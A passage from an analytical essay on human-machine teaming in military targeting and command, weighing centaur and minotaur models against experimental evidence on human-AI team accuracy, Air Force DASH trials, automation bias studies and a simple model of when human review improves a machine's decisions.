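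The levels also overlap. Barry and Wilcox write that the actions of small units increasingly affect strategy. If the crew over Kosovo had destroyed the church, the consequences might have reached NATO's political leaders within hours. A human in charge of strategy can't undo a tactical strike that a machine directed, so a commander who lets machines direct tactics is taking a strategic risk.

### The handler and the dog

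In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood objects to the image of the centaur itself, because a centaur is one creature whose human head controls the horse's legs as part of its own body. An autonomous system may do things the human didn't intend, possibly while she isn't watching. Wood prefers to compare the system to a military dog, which is trained and usually reliable but can still disobey, so its handler has to know when to keep it on the leash.

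Training would start much earlier under this model. A handler works with a dog while it is learning, and Wood wants an AI system's future operators to be present while engineers train it. They should see what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and should try to trick or "break" it. After a mission, they should help the technicians work out what went wrong and have some say in whether to retrain the system. He thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

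But trusting a dog isn't the same as predicting what it will do, and Wood concedes that owners aren't always good at predicting. An operator's gut feeling about a program could be equally misleading, especially if she rarely finds out whether its targets were genuine. A software update can also change a system overnight, as the 737 MAX pilots discovered, so an operator's familiarity with it can go out of date more suddenly than an owner's familiarity with a dog. And an army that buys a commercial model can't involve thousands of future users while the company trains it, though it could let some of them test each new version.

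Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for a bite. She must also stop an attack if she thinks the system would endanger too many civilians. This is fair only if she has had the training and influence he describes. Otherwise she becomes another of Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for the actions of a system she had little control over.

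Wood also says where the comparison fails. A dog's mistake affects one place, whereas a fault in networked software can appear in many weapons at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. One of his solutions is to pair a handler with the software and load it into different vehicles, so that she can keep working with the same software if a vehicle is lost.

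### The elephant and its driver

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) use a more dangerous animal, the elephant, as their metaphor. Two of them worked for a defence contractor and the third for the US Marine Corps' Warfighting Laboratory. Ancient armies used elephants to terrify and break up enemy formations, but a frightened elephant could turn on its own side. During the siege of Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the elephants of the Macedonian king Antigonus Gonatas. The elephants panicked and fled. Antigonus later kept his elephants with pigs so that the elephants would get used to them.

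An AI system can also fail when an enemy shows it something missing from its training. But the paper's main lesson comes from how King Pyrrhus of Epirus organised his elephant crews when he fought Rome. A driver, or mahout, controlled the elephant, while soldiers in a tower on its back fought. Feldman and colleagues would divide modern crews in the same way, with a soldier or commander running the battle and a separate AI operator watching how the software behaves.

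The operator would have several models, trained on different data, and could switch to another if one began to fail or turn the AI off altogether. This is meant to solve a problem with giving one soldier three weapons that all run the same model, which is that an enemy who finds a way to fool the model defeats all three. The soldier may also be overloaded. The centaur image shows one human and one machine, so it does not draw attention to the weapons' shared weakness or to the work of supervising the software during a fight.

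The driver would need to recognise when a situation is beyond a model's capabilities, which is a different skill from choosing targets. He would also be accountable for whether the model in use was effective and proportionate, and would have to shut it down if no suitable one was available. Responsibility is less concentrated than under Wood's model. After a wrongful strike, the fighter could blame the driver for supplying a bad model, while the driver blamed the fighter for sending it to the wrong place. An army would have to decide in advance what each of them is responsible for.

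The plan is weakest when the enemy jams the radio link. Feldman and colleagues would then hand supervision to an AI trained by observing the human operator, backed by simple fixed rules that could withdraw the weapon if it went unsupervised for too long or behaved oddly. They write that this preserves "a semblance of human oversight". It may well be safer than having no such restraints, but no person could stop an individual attack, so the human is out of the loop. Bainbridge's problem also arises in a new form, because the driver's main job is to watch a machine that usually works.

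### What a commander could do with this

Scharre's model at least gives commanders a practical step, which is to put a person in charge. The claim that "presence is not control" could easily become a criticism that applies to every accident without helping to prevent any. Kahn and colleagues avoid this by recommending standards that users must meet before they operate a system, designs that stay consistent between upgrades, and regular reviews of whether an organisation's rules still suit its technology. Armed forces are well placed to enforce the first of these, because they can require operators to train in a simulator and pass before using the system. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over misuse of its driver-assistance system, it added warnings through a software update but did not require drivers to take any training.

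The commander of the officer with forty targets could, for example, have her pick targets from the raw footage once a week before she sees the program's list. Like Bainbridge's hands-on shifts, that would keep up her skills, and the differences between the two lists would be worth investigating. He could also hide unsound targets among the forty during exercises and see how many she catches. Doing this in live operations would be riskier, because operators who know that some of the computer's errors are deliberate may stop trusting it.

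All this takes time and people, which the automation was supposed to save. Much of it is also outside a field commander's power, since others buy the software and design its screens. Better training can't settle every decision either. Somebody still has to decide whether the gun at the base fires or holds fire if its operator freezes, and Kahn's advice to "strike a balance" doesn't help with that. For that decision, the commander needs to know whether the operator is in or on the loop.

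A centaur advocate could accept most of the criticism. Scharre's model already required training and the right culture. Sparrow and Henschke note that he left open precisely how humans would be in charge, so the fighter pilot with his hands off the stick can count as the head of a centaur. Wood's objection applies more to the image of the centaur than to Scharre's account of it, because the human fail-safe in that account is needed only if the machine may do something the human didn't intend. Feldman and colleagues even present their elephant driver as an extension of the centaur.

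A definition this broad makes a centaur hard to distinguish from other teams. If distant supervision is enough, an inattentive supervisor who approves everything also leads a centaur, though Sparrow would call the same team a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke admit that redrawing the team's boundary can change the label, but doing so won't resolve this disagreement. Centaur advocates could define the word more firmly by how the human responds when the machine is wrong. If officers in an exercise approved unsound targets as readily as sound ones, their team would then not count as a centaur, even though every strike still needed a human's approval.

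## Do human-machine teams decide better than a human or machine alone?

Scharre's case for the centaur includes a testable prediction that a team that works well should outperform both the person and the machine if the two go wrong in different situations. Sparrow and Henschke would expect people to add less as machines improve. To find out who is right, researchers have to measure how well people do alone, the machine does alone and the two do together. Civilian researchers have done this many times, but most reported military trials leave out at least one of the three measurements, so the best evidence comes from civilian tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews.

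### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only papers that reported an original experiment with scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and enough detail to calculate how much the results varied. This excluded the many studies that test people with and without an AI tool but never test the tool by itself. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many experiments tested several versions of a task or tool.

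Some experiments counted correct answers and others measured the size of errors, so the researchers converted every result into a common unit, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's mean score − comparison's mean score) ÷ *s*

*s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. *J* is a correction factor slightly below 1 that offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If *g* is zero, the team did as well as the comparison, and if negative, the team did worse.

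On average, human-AI teams did worse than whichever partner did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the team would score 2.3 points lower than the better partner. Teams did better than humans alone, with an average *g* of +0.64, or 6.4 points on the same test. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which people improve with AI. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

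People who think a human must make every decision to kill have already ruled out the machine alone, so for them the relevant comparison is between the team and the human alone. That result, +0.64, supports giving the human an AI adviser. For anyone who would let the machine decide if it did better, the relevant result is −0.23, which compares the team with the better of the two partners. This is a demanding comparison because researchers know which partner was better only after seeing the scores. A commander has to choose beforehand and may not know whether her analysts or her software will cope better with an enemy who has just changed tactics, so a team that does slightly worse than the better partner could still be a sensible choice for her.

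### When adding a human helps

The results varied widely between experiments and depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. Teams did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study illustrate this. The study used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI with the same accuracy for both tasks, but people were much better at one of them:

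| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough estimate of what the people contributed assumes that they and the AI made mistakes independently, and that a team was right whenever both partners were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Out of 100 hotel reviews, both would get about 40 right and 12 wrong, so the other 48 would depend on whom the person believed. To reach 69 per cent, people had to choose correctly in about 29 of those 48 cases. They would have got 33 right by always siding with the AI. With the birds, only one partner would be right in about 36 cases out of 100, and people chose correctly in about 31 of them. The real mistakes probably overlapped more than this, but people were still much better at telling when to ignore the AI with birds, which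 they knew something about, than with hotel reviews, where they were guessing.

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, gives much the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. He says that a human who is better at the task is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". This adds to Bainbridge's worry about lost skills, because an officer who has stopped identifying targets herself may also lose the ability to judge when the software has misidentified one.

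The kind of task mattered too. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as the officer does when she approves or rejects a target. Teams did worse on these decision tasks, with a *g* of −0.27. In creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, *g* was +0.19. That result rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. This counts slightly against Barry and Wilcox's view that generative AI should be kept away from staff who write plans, because drafting a plan is closer to creating than to deciding and so may be one of the jobs where a person and an AI work best together.

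Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answers and having it state how confident it was, made no significant difference to how well teams did. Showing the officer an explanation beside each of her forty targets may give her more of the information that meaningful human control requires, but these experiments give little reason to think it would make her decisions more accurate.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the average loss was measured almost entirely on centaurs. It is not evidence that minotaurs would have done better, because hardly any of the experiments had a machine directing people.

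All these experiments are also old by AI standards. Machines have overtaken people at many more tasks since mid-2023, and if the pattern has held, those tasks have moved from the group in which teams gain to the group in which they lose. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found something similar in simulated chess teams, which gained when the partners were close in strength but not when one was far stronger. But newer AI might be a better partner, since people can now question it and ask it to try again, whereas most older systems just gave an answer.

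Average accuracy can also obscure the most serious errors. Suppose an AI working alone makes 27 mistakes in 100 cases, one of which is an attack on a hospital, while a team makes 31 mistakes, all of them missed enemy lorries. The AI has the better score, but most commanders would prefer the team. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that humans may be worth including even where they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent such rare disasters.

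### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The Air Force has divided command and control into more than 50 decisions, and each of the 2025 trials dealt with one of them.

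In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff had to work out what they could do about each unit or event in a simulated battle, such as attacking it or resupplying it. They ran one scenario by conventional methods and then a similar one with AI. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they decided seven times as fast with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions, while the machines made errors about as often as people did. The trial compared people with AI to people without it, so it couldn't show whether the machine would have done better alone. Practice on the first scenario may also account for some of the improvement.

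The second trial, that July, involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) cites one battle manager as saying that the process took about ten minutes without AI. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. The tools' error rates were again similar to those of humans. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, though the Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

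A list of 300 options is useful only if somebody can tell which ones will work, and at 70 per cent validity about 90 of them wouldn't. The software ranked its suggestions, so the bad ones may mostly have been near the bottom, where nobody would choose them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the final demonstrations compared humans alone with humans using the tools. But its speed and accuracy figures describe the software's recommendations, not what people chose after seeing them.

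In the third trial, in September 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to generate whole courses of action, for example for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to another base. American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the humans typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

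Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and imposed time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Humans and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the humans forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written material for its software. None of the tools was ready for operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

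The comparison was also lopsided, because it set the best of several tools against the operators as a group. The best human crew may have done much better than 48 per cent. The result is still relevant, because the Air Force included the unfamiliar problems and the stress in the expectation of facing both in a real war, where software that can handle them would have an advantage.

A larger gap is that the 97 per cent and 48 per cent figures compare machines with humans, and neither measures how well a human and machine work together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave the operators a starting point. If people completed those plans, the team beat the machine, but it may have done worse if they also spoiled some of the best tool's sound plans. Nobody tested the plans by fighting simulated battles to the end, so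 "viable" was a judgement about a plan rather than a measure of what it would have achieved.

The trials of 2026 were more ambitious, but the Air Force has released less data about them. In May, Air Force and Space Force crews used three AI functions in sequence to identify what was on the screen, match weapons to it and generate courses of action. One captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. That is one officer's impression, and a week's practice probably helped. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. In July another crew ran scenarios with and without the companies' tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the developers could see the results of each run as it happened, but she gives no figures.

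The people who run these trials also use the loop terms in their own way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has done all the recommending, prioritising and sequencing. That person would usually be described as in the loop, because nothing happens until she decides. Ohlund's description closely matches the officer with the ranked list of forty targets, and he presents this arrangement as a more advanced stage than one in which the human helps to create the options. The Air Force says a human will always decide, but its trials are moving towards the kind of team that Sparrow would call a minotaur.

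### Two games at the Army War College

Speed and viability scores are weak evidence of how a staff thinks when it uses AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which AI seems to have narrowed people's thinking or failed to widen it. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a game set in the Pacific, the instructors at first discouraged one team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the AI, Donovan, for a solution. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call this anchoring, which means that people stay close to a first suggestion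 even after they have reason to move on.

In the other exercise, students proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they hadn't just followed the machine. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't come up with a consideration that its data and instructions don't suggest. The evidence for that is weak, since the students missed Taiwan too. Their conclusion would also be much harder to defend as a general limit of AI now than when GPT-4o was a leading model.

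Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. The Pacific game shows that a staff can become attached to a bad machine-made plan, but not how often this happens. Staffs also become attached to bad plans that a senior officer suggested. To find out whether AI makes this worse, the college could give the same problem to many teams, some with AI and some without, and have judges score the plans without knowing which teams had used AI.

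### Letting the machine decide when it is confident

In nearly all of this research, a person handles every case. Under selective delegation, the machine instead decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis similarly divided the work in advance. Their combined results showed a small gain over the human or machine alone, whichever did better, but it could easily have been due to chance.

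Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the idea by asking online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, but the AI, again GPT-4o, could not. It gave each statement a probability of being true. The economists calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements with a probability of 0.8 were true.

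If *x* is the probability that a statement is true, a machine that decides alone answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. A person who sees *x* and does her own research has a different chance of being right, *V*(*x*). The economists estimated *V*(*x*) from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. The best policy is to give a case to a person if *V*(*x*) is larger than the machine's chance of being right, and otherwise to let the machine decide.

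At an *x* of 0.57, the machine would be right 57 per cent of the time and people about 64 per cent. At 0.81 the machine would be right 81 per cent of the time, but people who saw that figure managed only about 79 per cent, because they sometimes overruled it when they shouldn't have. People had the advantage between roughly 0.33 and 0.69, so the economists gave them those statements and automated the rest. They then compared several arrangements using new participants:

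| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

As with the hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's assessment of every statement did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. Selective delegation did better than either people or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases barely improved the results, so the benefit came from assigning each case to the right partner rather than having both work on it. Delegation also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, including the statements left entirely to the AI.

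The people who overruled the AI gave its probabilities about the right weight but had too much confidence in their own research. In the first round, 29 per cent of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. People can thus put in less effort because of a machine's advice and still follow it too rarely.

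In the experiment, when people judged every statement themselves with the AI's help, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than under selective delegation.

As AI improves, the best policy leaves fewer decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide on every statement.

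### What would change in war

Fact-checkers can look up the answers afterwards, and the economists calibrated the AI on tens of thousands of labelled statements. An army has far fewer confirmed answers to calibrate with. The enemy will also try to make the software give wrong answers with high confidence, for instance by building decoys that look like launchers. A machine that was right in 95 per cent of its confident cases last month may do far worse this month, and under selective delegation nobody would review those cases.

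The experiment also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they aren't in war. Suppose an army considers attacking a civilian lorry 20 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. If *x* is the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, the expected harm from attacking is 20 × (1 − *x*) and the expected harm from holding fire is *x*. Attacking is better only if *x* is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The software can do this calculation, but somebody has to choose the number 20. The ICRC wants people to make that kind of judgement about each attack rather than once for all of them.

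An army could avoid some of this by letting software remove vehicles from the target list when it classified them as civilian with high confidence, but not approve attacks by itself. This would let some launchers escape and give up much of the speed that makes automation attractive, as would a rule that human and machine must agree before an attack.

Selective delegation in both directions fits neither the centaur nor the minotaur label well. The team looks like a centaur because people set the thresholds, can change them and decide the hard cases. But the machine settles many cases alone and determines which ones people see, so the team also looks like a minotaur, for nearly the same reason as in the example of the officer's list of forty targets. The human is in the loop for targets identified with low confidence, but out of it for those identified with high confidence, unless someone is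 monitoring the machine and can stop it.

Centaur supporters can defend human leadership where people make the decision better than the machine does, or where the rare errors people prevent are bad enough to justify lower average performance. They can't assume that human review improves the decisions of a machine that is already better at the task. Sparrow and Henschke can cite the worse results when people review a better machine as a reason armies will be tempted to stop reviewing. But selective delegation doesn't require soldiers to take orders from a machine, and with GPT-4o it worked better than leaving every decision to the AI. Whether people should also review a machine's confident decisions depends on whether they would catch the mistakes among them.

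## Do people catch the machine's errors?

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations can correct a wrong one or replace a right one with a wrong one. Whether her review improves the results depends on how often the machine is wrong, what share of its wrong recommendations she corrects, and what share of its right ones she changes for the worse.

### A small model of review

Suppose a machine chooses between two options, such as striking a target and holding fire. A share *e* of its recommendations is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overrides a share *a* of the right ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so review changes accuracy by:

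*ec* − (1 − *e*)*a*

A reviewer might correct 60 per cent of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.60) and wrongly override 5 per cent of its right recommendations (*a* = 0.05). She would add 1.5 percentage points to its accuracy if its error rate (*e*) were 10 per cent, but subtract 3.7 points if it were 2 per cent, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to override. She breaks even when *e* equals *a*/(*a* + *c*), which here is about 7.7 per cent.

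Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose instead that a wrongful strike counts five times as much as a missed target. If the machine recommends a strike, a reviewer who rightly overrides it prevents a wrongful strike and gains five points, while one who wrongly overrides it misses a target and loses one point. If the machine recommends holding fire, a reviewer who rightly overrides it gains only one point, while one who wrongly overrides it causes a wrongful strike and loses five.

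| Per 1,000 recommendations | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 60 | 12 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 | 49 |
| Net gain, all mistakes equal | +15 | −37 |
| Net gain, reviewing only "strike" | +255 | +11 |
| Net gain, reviewing only "hold fire" | −165 | −233 |

With the heavier penalty, reviewing the better machine's strikes is again worthwhile, but barely. The same reviewer does harm at both error rates if she can also order strikes that the machine advised against. Her review of the machine's advice to hold fire would help only if more than about 29 per cent of that advice were wrong. An army with a reviewer like this should let her veto strikes but not add them, so that an attack requires human and machine to agree.

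In practice *c* and *a* tend to move together, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more sound advice. A high catch rate therefore does not by itself show good judgement. If all mistakes count equally, her review reduces the total only if she is more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one when the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, and more than 49 times as likely when it errs 2 per cent of the time. The reviewer in the example is 12 times as likely, so she would reduce mistakes at the 10 per cent error rate but add to them at 2 per cent.

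The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people followed more bad advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. If the reviewer caught only 30 per cent of the better machine's errors and still overrode 5 per cent of its right advice, even her review of strikes would do more harm than good. If she caught the same 30 per cent but overrode only 1 per cent of the right advice, her review would help. So an army needs to measure both rates under conditions close to those in which it will use the machine.

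### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people take advice in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of these ten, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

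After most of the ten identifications, participants received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

How often people changed their answer after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, which the experimenters measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They take this to mean that beginners distrust AI, people with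 a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve alone doesn't establish that, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. The people with the most background also changed their answers less often than those with the least, so if a low rate is a sign of aversion, the experts were the most averse group.

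Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time among those with little background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent of the time among those with the most. This suggests that knowing more about AI helped them choose when to follow its advice.

People who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18 per cent of the time after its advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. This is sensible, because someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. But the average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Much of the experiment therefore measured people who could hardly do the task,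 so its results may be a poor guide to how trained analysts would behave.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

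| Easier rounds with advice from the AI | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice. Their totals, 516 and 1,592, are about what one would expect if they include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. People could follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice was wrong, so the rate for each piece of wrong advice should be about double. That fits the estimates in the last row, which come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and performance in practice. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals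 are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

Even 8.3 per cent may understate how easily bad advice misled the cadets, because participants whose first answer was wrong could not be talked out of a right one. Wrong first answers were probably more common among the public, who got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. The gap between the groups may therefore be wider than the estimates suggest among people who started with the right answer.

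The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Doubling them in the same way would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The most likely explanation is that the count includes participants who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer. These figures can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were much more prone to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and they can't provide a value for *a* in the model of review.

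West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the cadets did better. They acknowledge that they can't prove it. They had no untrained cadets for comparison, and West Point selects its students. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also mostly men, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries.

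The comparison is even harder because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, after many people had become familiar with chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But the experiment measured how readily people follow an AI, and three years of using chatbots could well have changed that. A new public sample from 2025 would have solved this problem.

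One result also casts some doubt on the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. When the model controlled for being at West Point, a participant's AI background didn't significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets may have learned something that the index doesn't measure, such as care in checking an identification, or the data may be too sparse to show the effect, since the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total.

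The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the research. In the article, Horowitz says the study suggests that training could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". It is also uncertain how the same cadets would perform as tired officers who had to review 200 targets in a week.

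The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The matched public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so this habit made the cadets easier to mislead with a false label. A manufacturer's exaggerated test results could mislead an army in the same way.

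### When people can't check the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They told participants they were flying an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each round, eight aerial images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

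The robot disagreed with the participant at random in half the rounds. When it did, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, most of them presumably students, and 67.3 per cent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent. Because most first answers were right and the robot disagreed at random, most of its disagreements were wrong.

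The robot's appearance mattered little. Online, participants reversed their answers after 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. They were influenced more by how intelligent they thought the robot was. On average, they rated it better at the task than themselves, although it had told them that it could make mistakes.

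The participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, could no longer see the image, and were not told whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Taking a second opinion is reasonable in that position, unless one knows that the opinion is worthless. But the result is worrying for an army, because if a machine fails in the field and its users never learn which targets were genuine, they may go on deferring to it.

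The results differ from those at West Point partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. Cadets who doubted the AI could also check the aircraft against a guide to its features, while the drone operators had only a fading memory to rely on. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task wasn't a model of how armed forces identify targets. It is closer to the situation of an officer who sees a program's verdict without the footage than to that of one who can watch the footage herself.

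People were somewhat less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy on the robot's advice, which could lead to killing, than from enemy to civilian. Participants were similarly wary in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting. Many of those advised by a robot wrote that they questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. This gives some support to Scharre's view that people can remain moral agents after machines take over other jobs. But people aren't always good judges of what influences them, and someone who would never let a machine decide whether killing is right may still accept its judgement of who is an enemy.

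### What happens with experts

Expertise helps people catch a machine's errors, but studies in medicine suggest that experts still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

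In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

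The counts imply that the AI alone would have got about 87.5 per cent of cases right, so physicians with the AI did better than physicians without it but worse than the AI alone. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases (*e* = 12.5 per cent). Treated as reviewers of its answers, the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases (*c* is about 34 per cent) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (*a* is about 10 per cent). Their review therefore lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Reviewers with these rates would break even if the AI were wrong in about 24 per cent of cases.

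If each AI error they caught had mattered five times as much as each right answer they rejected, the gain would have outweighed the loss, 155 to 67.

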